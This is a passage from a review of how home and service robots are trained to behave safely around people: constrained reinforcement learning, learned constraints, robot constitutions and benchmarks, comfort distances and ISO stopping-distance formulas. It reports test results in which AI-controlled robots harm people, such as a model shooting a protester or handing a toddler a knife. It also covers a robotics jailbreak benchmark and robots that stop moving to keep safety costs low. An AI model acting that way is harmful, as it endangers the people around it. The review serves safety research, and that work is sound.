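| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%; 43.4 | 45.0%; 18.2 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

SafeVLA sharply reduced how often the robot broke safety rules in every task, without making it less successful. But the robot still broke a rule about eight times in an average fetching run, which would be far too often if the rules protected people.

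SafeVLA also behaved more safely in unfamiliar conditions. Across 81 types of scene, its average score for unsafe behaviour was 1.0, against 10.5 for the policy trained on task reward alone. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to propose five new safety rules, and SafeVLA broke these much less often than the other policy. But the original rules already covered at least 95% of the violations, so this test gives little evidence about hazards outside those rules.

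The closest thing to a test on new tasks used goals and instructions so unfamiliar that the robots almost always failed. SafeVLA's average cost, a measure of unsafe behaviour, was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the policy trained on task reward alone. One reason is that it often stopped moving when it was making no progress, which keeps the cost low but would get in people's way in a narrow hallway. The result also counts against the view that safe behaviour must be learned within each task, because if a robot stays careful when it cannot do the job, at least some of its carefulness does not depend on the job.

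Zhang and colleagues later ran a trained policy on a physical robot, which picked up objects while avoiding obstacles. Because simulated and real images differ, they used other networks to convert the camera images into object positions and orientations. Joint training was supposed to make this kind of fixed signal unnecessary, and the signal cannot represent a glance or a hesitation.

### What a limit on average cost permits

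A robot can meet a limit on average cost and still cause an occasional disaster. Ignoring the discount γ, an average cost of at most b guarantees only that the chance of a run costing k or more is at most b/k. With b = 2.32, up to 2.3% of runs could cost 100 or more, or every run could include at least one violation. SafeVLA also gives every violation the same cost, so if engineers added people to the simulation without changing this, knocking someone down would count the same as bumping into a door.

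*VLSA* (2025) similarly objects that training of this kind treats safety as a soft objective and provides no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary once the robot is at work. Zhang and colleagues' training did improve the worst runs, reducing their safety cost to about one thirty-fifth of the worst under task reward alone. But a test of 200 runs has an 82% chance of missing an accident that happens once in a thousand runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future training could also target the average over the worst runs, which would put more weight on rare disasters.

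*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) instead changes how the policy network learns. It trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid breaking a rule, much as reachability analysis does. The policy learns only from the task reward when the robot can still avoid a violation, and otherwise learns only to get back to safety. In simulated fetching tests, where a run succeeded only if the robot reached its goal without a single violation, ShieldVLA succeeded in 49% of runs and SafeVLA in 34%. ShieldVLA also had a lower average violation score, 5.5 compared with 9.0.

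In a separate navigation test, Tayal and Nambi kept the second network but used its estimate as a penalty at every step. Success fell from 54% to 33%, which suggests that much of the gain came from separating the two kinds of learning. The finished policy still runs without a safety layer, and half of the fetching runs ended in failure or a violation. Supporters of the second view could accept a simple safety layer as a last resort, since a robot can have one and still learn good behaviour within each task.

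### Scarce examples and repeated training

A robot can learn to avoid an accident from examples only if its data contain accidents or near misses. According to the survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues, data on failures and near misses during contact are scarce. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their method needs enough experience of nearly unsafe situations, which is hard to get where unsafe events are very rare.

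The usual reply is to create the dangers in simulation. This made a large difference in SafeVLA. When Zhang and colleagues trained the object-finding robot in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its average safety cost rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. To find rare cases with less sampling, Sun and colleagues took more samples where their network made mistakes. They needed about 40% fewer samples to recognise nearly the same share of unsafe moments (87.9% against 89.2%). *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the robot on the future costs that a video model predicts for its actions. All of these methods depend on realistic simulations or predictions, and it is much harder to simulate a resident changing her mind halfway through a handover than to simulate a stove.

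Repeating the training for each task also takes a lot of computation. SafeVLA needed 15 million simulated steps for each of the simpler tasks and 25 million for fetching, on eight data-centre processors. Physical practice costs even more. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that feedback from real robot runs is expensive to collect, and that a robot exploring unsafe actions can do physical damage. Developers can reply that this training happens before the robot enters anyone's home, and that simulation keeps getting cheaper. But a home robot may have hundreds of jobs, and people combine them in ways nobody planned.

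Jobs can also be cancelled partway through. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot which abandons a delivery while holding a full container still has to put it down safely. If it learned to handle hot tea only as part of delivering it, it may not stay careful when the resident says she no longer wants any. Developers could train one network on many jobs, including interrupted ones, and spread the training effort across all of them. The robot would then learn about people across tasks, and might not need to start again with each new one.

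## The view that it can be learned across many tasks and then reused

Supporters of the third view expect a robot to share knowledge between tasks without behaving the same way in all of them. For instance, what it learns about how people respond to an approaching arm would help it both in the hallway and during the knife handover.

To put this formally, let J(π, f) be the total of some quantity f that a policy π can expect over one run. Let rₖ be the reward for task k, and let c be a cost for treating people badly. In every task, the robot should then

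maximise J(π, rₖ) subject to J(π, c) ≤ 0

The third view is that a robot can learn one cost, c, from some tasks and apply it to others. The cost stays the same when the task and its reward change. Engineers who build a single safety layer write something like c by hand, while supporters of learning within each task would give every task its own cost, cₖ.

### The side-effects argument

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early version of this idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They describe a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for everything else the robot might damage. They call such damage a negative side effect.

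*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges that designers could deal with side effects separately for each task. It proposes a more general approach because side effects may be more alike across tasks than the tasks' goals are. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, and a factory control robot should avoid knocking over very similar objects. The paper suggests learning a penalty for side effects by training over many tasks, with separate parameters for the penalty and the task. Developers could then keep the penalty when they change the task. A penalty that had proved safe in one task might also be easier to certify for others.

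This proposal was cautious and included no experiments. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the separation "might" speed up learning where it makes sense to keep one component and not the other. As a first test, they suggested a toy world with a fixed goal and obstacles rearranged for every run. Eventually, they wanted the penalty to transfer to totally new applications.

People are harder to protect this way than vases. The simplest penalty measures how far the present state is from the starting state, but it would make a robot resist change from any source, including other agents. In the hallway, the resident changes the state by walking, so the robot could reduce its penalty by blocking her way. A better method compares the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy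 box may do harm. Amodei and colleagues add that side effects are only a stand-in for harm to other people's interests, so the robot has no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

Later work mostly pursued the penalty on changing the environment, technically called an "impact regularizer". According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), researchers built simulated grid worlds in which an agent had to reach a goal without causing irreversible changes. The same review reports some success with inverse reward design, which treats the reward a designer writes down as incomplete. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) connects the problem to later tasks. For example, a broken plate matters because someone will want to eat from it tomorrow. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) covers the difficulties with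 these penalties.

### Inferring a rule from what experts avoid

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents multi-task inverse constraint learning, a method that comes close to the 2016 proposal. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The method infers the rule from safe behaviour, whereas constrained training, such as SafeVLA's, starts with a known rule and produces behaviour that follows it.

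For each task, the method needs the reward and recordings of an expert doing the job safely. It also needs a set of candidate constraints, each of which assigns a cost to every combination of state and action. It then works as follows:

1. Discard any candidate that an expert violates in any task.
2. Choose one of the remaining candidates. For each task, train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while obeying that candidate.
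3. Compare these policies with the experts. If a policy earns more by doing something the expert never did, the expert probably had a reason to refrain. Choose a new candidate that makes the policies as costly as possible compared with the experts.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, then keep the candidate that does best on demonstrations held back for checking.

In the third step, the method looks for the constraint c that maximises

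Σₖ [ J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c) ]

where πₖ is the trained policy for task k and πₖᴱ is the expert's. The full version also adds up the differences from earlier rounds and includes a term that keeps the choice from swinging too much between rounds.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues prove that, for a single task, this kind of search leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert. The policy may break the true constraint slightly more than the expert does, but the gap shrinks as the search continues. The proof doesn't require finding the true constraint, which may be impossible because demonstrations can't distinguish between constraints that differ only in places the expert never goes.

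### Why one task can produce too strict a rule

Suppose the home robot can cross the kitchen by squeezing behind the resident while she is at the stove, going round the table, or going past the back door. Only squeezing behind her is unsafe. In the first task, carrying plates to the dishwasher, the expert always goes round the table.

Many training methods encourage a policy to keep trying different actions. Suppose that, at some point in training, the policy squeezes behind the resident in 70% of runs, goes round the table in 20% and goes past the back door in 10%. Each forbidden crossing carries a penalty of 1.

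| Candidate rule | Policy's average cost | Expert's cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never squeeze behind her | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Never squeeze behind her or use the back-door route | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The stricter rule gives the larger difference, so the method selects it, although the route past the back door is harmless. Kim, Swamy and colleagues identify this tendency to forbid everything the expert didn't do, including safe actions, as a weakness of learning from one task.

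In a second task, taking out the rubbish, the expert goes past the back door. The expert's cost under the stricter rule is 1, so the method discards that rule and keeps the right one. The robot can then use either safe route in a third task, such as fetching a broom.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim, Swamy and colleagues give two conditions under which a learned constraint also works for new rewards. The stronger condition guarantees that the method can identify the true constraint exactly, apart from its scale. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions. Each expert must be the best safe policy for its reward and must be able to get more reward by breaking the constraint. No expert's pattern of behaviour may be a mixture of the others'.

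The number of experts required grows very quickly. A kitchen floor divided into 100 squares has 10,000 states if the robot and the resident can each stand on any square. If the robot can move in four directions or stay where it is, there are 50,000 state-action pairs, so the condition requires 50,000 experts. Kim, Swamy and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong. They add that exact identification is often unnecessary, because a robot may have reason to visit only some of the states.

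The weaker condition concerns average behaviour. It assumes that old and new tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the number of training tasks K satisfies

K ≥ O( log(|F| / δ) × (2T)² / ε² )

Here |F| is the number of candidate constraints and T is the number of steps in a run. δ is the chance that the estimate of how much more a policy violates a constraint than the expert is wrong by more than ε. With 1,000 candidates, ε at a tenth of 2T, and δ at 5%, the expression comes to about 990 tasks, before a constant factor that the O leaves out. With enough tasks and enough rounds of search, the robot will on average be nearly as safe in new tasks as the experts and earn nearly as much reward.

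A home robot might meet this condition if its new jobs resembled its old ones. If it had trained only on cleaning, helping someone out of bed would fall outside its training distribution. Even for familiar kinds of jobs, the guarantee applies only to the average across jobs, so it allows serious violations in a few.

In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze to reach ten different goals. It could pass through the walls, but received a penalty of 1 for each step it spent inside them. The demonstrations came from expert policies trained with the true walls. With demonstrations of all ten tasks, the method matched the experts' performance and safety after one round, and later recovered approximately the whole maze. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining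 their outputs also failed.

These results support learning from many tasks together, since the same demonstrations were much less useful when used one task at a time. But the maze contained no people. The robot had also seen demonstrations for all ten goals, so the experiment didn't test the learned walls on a new task.

Above all, the walls were the same in every task because the researchers had built the maze that way. They assume that the constraint and the dynamics are consistent across tasks, and the method does not test this. If the home robot's demonstrations include the knife handover, in which an expert comes within half a metre of the resident, the method has to discard the half-metre rule for every task. The robot could then be too bold when carrying tea down the hallway, whereas a fixed rule made it too cautious for the handover.

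A rule such as "come within half a metre of the resident only when she is reaching for the object" would fit both demonstrations, but a developer would have to include her outstretched hand in the state and such a rule among the candidates. Similarly, a constraint learned from robots with empty hands could let a robot carrying tea get too close to stop in time, because it has to brake gently.

### Separating the rules of a task from a person's habits

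A robot might also reuse what it learns about a particular person. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the rules of a task from conventions, which are arbitrary solutions that partners settle on together. For example, two people who meet in a hallway must avoid colliding whatever their habits are, but whether they pass on the left or the right is a convention.

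Their network has a task module, shared by all partners, and a separate module for each partner. The task module outputs a probability g for each action and a list of numbers, z, that describes the situation. The module for partner i uses z to produce its own probabilities, hᵢ. The network multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z)

Suppose the task module gives 0.5 to passing a resident on the left, 0.5 to passing her on the right and 0 to driving straight at her. She usually makes room on the left, so the partner module gives these actions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The products are 0.4, 0.05 and 0, which rescale to probabilities of 0.89, 0.11 and 0. The robot never drives straight at her, whatever the partner module outputs, because the task module gives that action 0.

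Multiplication alone doesn't ensure that each module learns the right part, so Shih and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the task module, g, towards the average of the best responses to all the training partners. The task module then learns any response that is best with every partner. When the best response differs between partners, it spreads its probability over the good options, and the partner module then selects among them. They prove that, if each best response is a single definite action, this average contains all the information about how best responses vary between partners.

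To check whether people carry conventions from one task to another, they asked 23 pairs to play an online game. In each situation, both players scored if they independently chose the same good option. The pairs had five tries at three situations and then moved to a new task with three more. Two of the new situations each had two equally good options. On their first try at the new task, the pairs coordinated much better when those two options were the same as before than when they had changed.

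Shih and colleagues then tested the network on a larger version of this game, a block-placing task and a small version of the card game Hanabi. With the added penalty, it generally adapted to a new partner in a familiar task better than the other methods did. In the first two games, it was also tested on a changed task with familiar partners and no further practice, and it again outperformed a network that had separate partner modules but no penalty. Most partners were programs, although some copied choices from the study with people.

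This is good evidence that a machine can reuse what it learns about a partner's habits, but only indirect support for reusing safe behaviour. In this design, "don't collide" is a rule, so it belongs to the task module, which developers must train again for each new task. The resident's habits carry over, but only where the value of each option stays the same. For example, she may take a cup by its body, but she should take a knife by its handle. A stranger on the pavement has no history with the robot, so it would have to start with an untrained partner module.

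### Rules in plain language

More recent projects start with foundation models, large networks that have already learned about people and objects from broad data. A developer can then state a rule in words instead of inferring it from demonstrations. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) defines a robot constitution as rules of safe behaviour in natural language, which developers place at the start of the model's prompt. Developers can use the same constitution with any task, and the model has to work out what the rules require for each one.

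The researchers tested constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of safety questions. They also developed ways to amend the rules automatically, which raised the share of answers that met the benchmark's standard from 68.7% to 80.6% for one machine-written constitution. The amendments tended to make the rules more general, which is encouraging for reusing them, but about one answer in five was still wrong.

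A later version, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models can apply such knowledge to physical situations. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, give the example that a robot should not hand a hot cup of coffee to a child. In one part of the benchmark, a model watches videos and must identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury. This part contains 94 videos with realistic injuries and 193 without, and five people rated each one.

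Another part gives the model a written limit for a particular robot body. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), each arm can carry 10 kilograms, and the robot must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kilograms. The model has to point to the objects the robot may lift. Only 17 of the 164 prompts in this part come under "safety and special conditions". Many of the others concern grippers and materials, so a good score is not mainly evidence of good behaviour around people.

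Jindal and colleagues also trained a model to reason about safety and checked whether this made it worse at pointing to objects. They found no statistically significant drop, although accuracy fell by 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points on the two kinds of pointing they report separately. *ARC* (2026) also reports that, on ASIMOV-2.0, models understand danger better in text than in video, and none reasons adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Smaller models that run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in the cloud.

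Google DeepMind's newer robots use a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to plan the job and call on a VLA to carry out the movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The reasoning model resembles a safety layer that can interpret context, but it also plans the job, so there is no independent check on its judgement.

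In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and a benchmark that tests whether robots resist dangerous instructions disguised as routine tasks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% resistance to such instructions for Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for ER 2. Google DeepMind did not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark. It describes Argon as a simulation engine that helped to develop Gemini Robotics 2.5, so the figure doesn't measure the new VLA's safety. Refusing dangerous instructions is also a different skill from noticing a resident who steps into the robot's path during a harmless task.

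### From answering questions to controlling a robot

A model can answer a safety question correctly and still make the robot do the wrong thing. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always gave safe answers when the scenarios were described in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose the scenarios to expose failures, so these figures don't predict how often such accidents would happen in homes.

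Models also differ greatly in what they have learned in general. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put models in control of a simulated robot whose only job was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. All the models had the same delivery task, so the difference came from the models themselves. This supports the idea that restraint can come from outside the task, but developers cannot assume that every general model has it.

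Refusals may also be tied to particular tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test in which three models controlling real robot arms were told to do five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the testers divided the trials evenly among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials.

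Some rules also require a memory of earlier jobs. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The robot may have a rule against using a dirty cloth, but the paint doesn't show on the dark fabric. To follow the rule, it has to remember that it didn't finish rinsing the cloth, or check the cloth again.

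The simplest shared rule is to stop when someone comes too close. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. It gives no success rate, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is not a guaranteed safety-rated feature. The company's model card for ER 2 also forbids using the model in safety-critical work. Even if the feature worked perfectly, it would block the knife handover just as the half-metre rule does, and someone would still have to decide what distance is too close in the hallway.

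## Is there one right distance to keep from people?

The half-metre and thirty-centimetre rules in the earlier examples were only round numbers. To choose a real distance, a developer can draw on two kinds of research. Psychologists and roboticists have measured how close people will let a robot come, and safety engineers have worked out how much room a machine needs to stop before it touches someone. The two distances can differ. The resident may feel at ease when the robot is too close to stop in time, or uneasy when it is too far away to hurt her.

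### Hall's four zones

Roboticists most often use distances from Edward T. Hall, an American anthropologist who coined the word "proxemics" and described four zones around a person in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) scores robots by how long they spend in each zone.

| Zone | Distance from the person | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Under 0.45 m | Embracing, whispering |
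| Personal | 0.45–1.2 m | Talking at arm's length |
| Social | 1.2–3.6 m | More formal conversation |
| Public | Over 3.6 m | Public speaking |

Hall relied on observations and interviews, mainly with middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States, and warned that the distances vary between cultures and individuals. Each zone also suits particular activities, so the right distance depends on what people are doing. For example, thirty centimetres is right for whispering but too close for giving a lecture. Because the zones describe people who are interacting, they offer little guidance on how far to stay from a bystander who is just walking down the hallway.

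### How close people let a robot come

Preferred distances vary even more with robots. In one series of laboratory experiments, about 40% of participants were comfortable with a robot inside Hall's intimate zone, while the others preferred roughly the distance they would keep from a person. In another experiment, older people stopped an approaching small humanoid robot when it was 1.6 to 1.8 metres away. A robot that kept the average of these distances would be too close to some people and needlessly far from others.

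Part of the variation comes from differences between people. In *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, Takayama and Pantofaru (2009) tested 30 people. Sometimes the person walked up to the robot, and sometimes the robot approached, either on its own or under remote control. People with experience of pets or robots needed less space. More agreeable people went closer to the robot, while people who were more neurotic or disliked robots wanted more space when it came towards them.

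When the robot's head pointed at participants' faces instead of their legs, women's minimum comfortable distance increased, but men's decreased. Thirty people is a small sample for so many comparisons, so any one of these effects could be due to chance. But Mumm and Mutlu (2011) also linked distance to gaze and attitude in *Human-robot proxemics*, where people who disliked a robot kept further away when it looked at them. A delivery robot can't know in advance which strangers on a pavement dislike it.

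How much distance people want also depends on the robot. According to *SensHRPS* (2025), a paper on using eye-tracking to measure comfort, people often keep more distance from robots that are taller or more humanlike, and the robot's facial expressions and social role also affect the distance. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) reports that pedestrians feel less comfortable with faster robots and want more room when passing them. It adds that people keep different zones around robots than around each other, although many roboticists still use Hall's figures.

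Comfort also depends on whether a robot passes in front of a person or behind. In two laboratory tests with 41 people in total, a robot drove at 0.35 metres per second past participants who stood still. With a humanoid, average comfort was 5.47 out of 7 when it passed in front and 4.19 when it passed behind. With a plain wheeled vehicle, the averages were 5.36 and 4.87. Passing on the left or the right made no clear difference. Participants could not see the robot behind them, but some heard it and felt the floor vibrate. They had nothing to do except pay attention to the robot. The resident might not notice a robot behind her while she is washing up, or she might be more startled when she does.

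It is also unclear which part of the robot the distance should be measured from. *CALM* (2026) describes an experiment in which a humanoid walked towards seated people at 0.4 metres per second, with its hands between 0 and 45 centimetres in front of its torso. If a robot's torso stops half a metre from someone while its hands are 45 centimetres in front, the hands are only 5 centimetres from that person. A minimum distance measured from the torso therefore lets the hands come much closer to people when the robot is carrying a tray than when its arms are by its sides.

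The factors that matter most for reusing a rule across tasks have been studied least. *Personal Space in Human-Robot Interaction at Work*, by Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues, points to a gap in research on context, including room size and how mentally busy the person is. Oechsner and colleagues (2025) knew of no systematic research on how the object in a handover affects the distance people prefer. There is some evidence about the activity itself. In tests with a care robot, people were comfortable with it half a metre away, the closest distance tried, and more strongly preferred it to approach from the front when the task needed more coordination.

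Combining these experiments is difficult. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had to estimate some of the data for their review and meta-analysis, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, from published figures and text or get it by email. *SensHRPS* also notes that researchers use very different tasks and ways of measuring distance. A single average would hide differences between the experiments as well as between people.

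Even for one person and one robot, comfort does not suddenly begin at a particular distance. In the passing tests, it rose smoothly, and this curve fitted the ratings well:

C = 1 + A(1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

C is comfort on a scale from 1 to 7, and d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the person. A sets how high comfort can rise, and σ sets how far away the robot must be for comfort to approach that limit. With A = 5 and σ = 0.4 metres, for example, a comfort rating of 4 requires a distance of 0.54 metres, and 5.5 requires 0.86 metres. The curve doesn't determine which rating is good enough. A hospital might accept 4 from a robot rushing a defibrillator to a patient but require 5.5 from one collecting laundry.

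### The distance a robot needs to stop

Physical safety allows a more exact answer. ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods, called speed and separation monitoring, requires a robot to keep far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. The minimum distance is

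S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

Sₕ is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and brakes. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensors before they detect it. Z covers uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot, and the specification writes this uncertainty as two terms.

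Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the specification assumes when the system does not measure how fast people are moving. The robot is moving at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a halt.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, Sₕ | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
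| Robot's movement while reacting, Sᵣ | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while braking, Sₛ | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| Margins, C + Z | Set at 0.2 m in total | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance, S | | 1.09 m |

More than half of the total comes from the person's movement. If a better sensor shortens the reaction time, both the person and the robot cover less ground before the robot starts to brake. If a child ran towards the robot at 3 metres per second, the minimum distance would rise to 1.65 metres.

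The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added this method to the standard's second part, which covers complete robot installations. The standard is for factories, not homes, but the same calculation can be applied to a robot in a hallway.

In the formula, the robot's task affects the distance only through the robot's speed, its load and the time it needs to stop. For example, the robot carrying tea can't brake harder than 1 metre per second squared without spilling it. The next table uses the same reaction time, walking speed and margins as before.

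| Robot | Braking time | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed, at 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.09 m |
| Carrying tea, at 1 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.56 m |
| Carrying tea, at 0.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.34 m |
| Carrying tea, at 0.08 m/s | 0.08 s | 0.50 m |

A developer can measure how gently the robot must brake with the tray and put that number into the formula, instead of writing a special rule for tea. The robot can then keep its speed and stay well away from people, or move very slowly and pass close to them. The best argument for a common rule is that it can set a different distance for each job without being rewritten.

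But the formula only covers how to avoid contact, not how bad contact would be. If the robot moves and brakes the same way with a knife as with a sponge of the same weight, the formula gives 1.09 metres for both.

Like the half-metre rule, the formula prevents the handover. Even if the robot is barely moving, the person's movement during the reaction time and the margins add up to 0.36 metres. ISO/TS 15066 has another method for such cases, power and force limiting, which allows contact if the force stays below a limit for that part of the body. The limit for sustained contact is 65 newtons on the face and 210 on the back or shoulders. These limits are for blunt surfaces, so meeting them doesn't mean it is safe to present a blade. Someone also has to decide when the robot should switch from keeping its distance to limiting its force, which depends on the task.

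People's comfort can't replace this calculation. The 40% of participants who accepted a robot within 45 centimetres would be well inside the 1.09 metres that the empty-handed robot needs at 1 metre per second. At 0.2 metres per second, with the same brakes, the robot needs only 0.48 metres, but that distance may still be uncomfortable, because people in the passing tests were least comfortable at the closest distances, especially behind their backs.

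### How benchmarks turn distance into a score

Researchers who train robots for social navigation, meaning travel among pedestrians, need numbers they can calculate automatically. They usually choose a distance and count how often the robot comes closer than that. There is little agreement on which distance to choose.

Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, measure time within 0.25 metres ("intimate") and 0.45 metres ("personal"), though Hall's intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SONG*, use a single threshold of 0.5 metres. Gong, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, count time within 1.2 metres. The table shows whether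 a robot that passes someone at 0.4 or 0.6 metres falls within each threshold.

| Threshold | Used by | Passing at 0.4 m | Passing at 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | Soualhi and colleagues | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 0.45 m | Soualhi and colleagues; Trepella and colleagues; Gong and colleagues | Too close | Acceptable |
| 0.5 m | Huang and colleagues | Too close | Acceptable |
| 1.2 m | Trepella and colleagues; Gong and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Too close | Too close |

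The names of the scores can be misleading. In *SONG*, "personal space compliance" is the share of time a robot stays at least 0.5 metres away, so a high score is good. In *FLUX*, "social compliance" is the share of time within 1.2 metres, so a high score means the robot spent more time close to people. How researchers measure the gap also matters. Trepella and colleagues measure from the robot's edge to the person's edge, which gives a smaller number than measuring between their centres.

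Some researchers also use the distances in training, as a penalty in the robot's reward. Gong and colleagues subtract 0.5 at every step for each pedestrian within 0.45 metres. Beyond that, the penalty starts at 0.1 and shrinks to zero at 1.2 metres. The robot gets 5 for each metre it moves closer to its goal, so one step in someone's intimate zone cancels the reward for 10 centimetres of progress. They chose the numbers so that avoiding people would not outweigh making progress. That balance may be sensible, but it was the designers' choice and did not come from Hall or from the people the robot passes.

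Soualhi and colleagues use a subtler penalty. They add up the discomfort around all the people the robot can detect to get a cost, Cₜ, and then reward the robot for changes in that cost:

rₜ = −λ(Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁)

The weight λ sets how much these changes matter. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving −λ times the final cost minus the initial cost. If later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, a robot that entered someone's space and left again would have its whole penalty refunded. The term therefore mostly guides the robot during learning and does little to penalise having been close to someone.

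It still helped in simulation. In a corridor with 15 simulated people, one type of policy increased its average minimum distance from 0.16 to 0.67 metres and its success rate from 72% to 74%, though the robot still collided with someone in 23% of runs. Soualhi and colleagues calculated the distances only for successful runs, so the improvement does not cover runs that ended in a collision. When they made λ too large, the robot became overcautious and reached its goal less often.

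Wang and colleagues got the opposite result when they penalised their robot for each step within 1.2 metres of a pedestrian. Its success rate fell from 91.4% to 85.0%, and its rate of collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.4% to 11.5%. The time it spent within 1.2 metres of people also rose, from 0.19 to 0.42 seconds per run.

The size of the penalties may help to explain this. Within 0.45 metres of a person, the robot was penalised 0.1 ten times a second, so five seconds there brought the same penalty as a collision, which also ended the run. Early in training, a robot stuck in a crowd may therefore have had little reason to avoid a collision. Soualhi and colleagues' penalty would cause less of this problem, because the robot gets most of it back by moving away. But the two experiments also used different simulators and networks, so this explanation would need to be tested separately.

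### Good distance scores for bad robots

A robot can score well on keeping its distance from people while failing at its task. Huang and colleagues compared four navigation policies with people who steered the simulated robot from a keyboard. In the hardest scenes, the people reached the goal in 80% of runs and stayed at least 0.5 metres from pedestrians for 85.2% of the time. A policy called NoMaD kept that distance for 94.4% of the time but reached the goal in only 3% of runs. In 96% of runs, it failed by hitting walls or other fixed obstacles. Another policy, NavDP, had the best distance score, 96.3%, although 34% of its runs ended in a collision with a pedestrian.

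Much of this problem comes from averaging over time. A robot that crosses an empty room for 29 seconds and runs into someone in the 30th has kept its distance for almost 97% of the run. Similarly, a robot can stay within SafeVLA's limit on average cost and still have a serious accident.

The tests by Trepella and colleagues are more informative about comfort because people met a physical robot and then rated it. They ran each of eight control programs five times in each of eight situations, 320 runs in total. The robot was a small wheeled vehicle with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second. Thirty volunteers rated its safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight on scales from 1 to 5, without being told which program was running.

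In one situation, the robot had to turn into a narrow passage as someone was coming out. The program that kept the greatest distance, with an average minimum of 0.83 metres, reached the goal in only one of five runs. It tended to stop mid-turn just as the person appeared, and its average rating was 2.38. Another program came within 0.50 metres on average, but it reached the goal in three runs and got the highest rating, 3.85. People also rated it as safer, at 4.00 compared with 3.62.

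Trepella and colleagues ran each program only five times in each situation, so they treat most such differences as tendencies. The volunteers were also aged 20 to 40, and most had some familiarity with robots. Still, the result is easy to understand, because a robot that stops in a doorway keeps its distance but blocks the way, and a person trying to get out may mind being blocked more than she values the distance.

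### When ordinary walking counts as a collision

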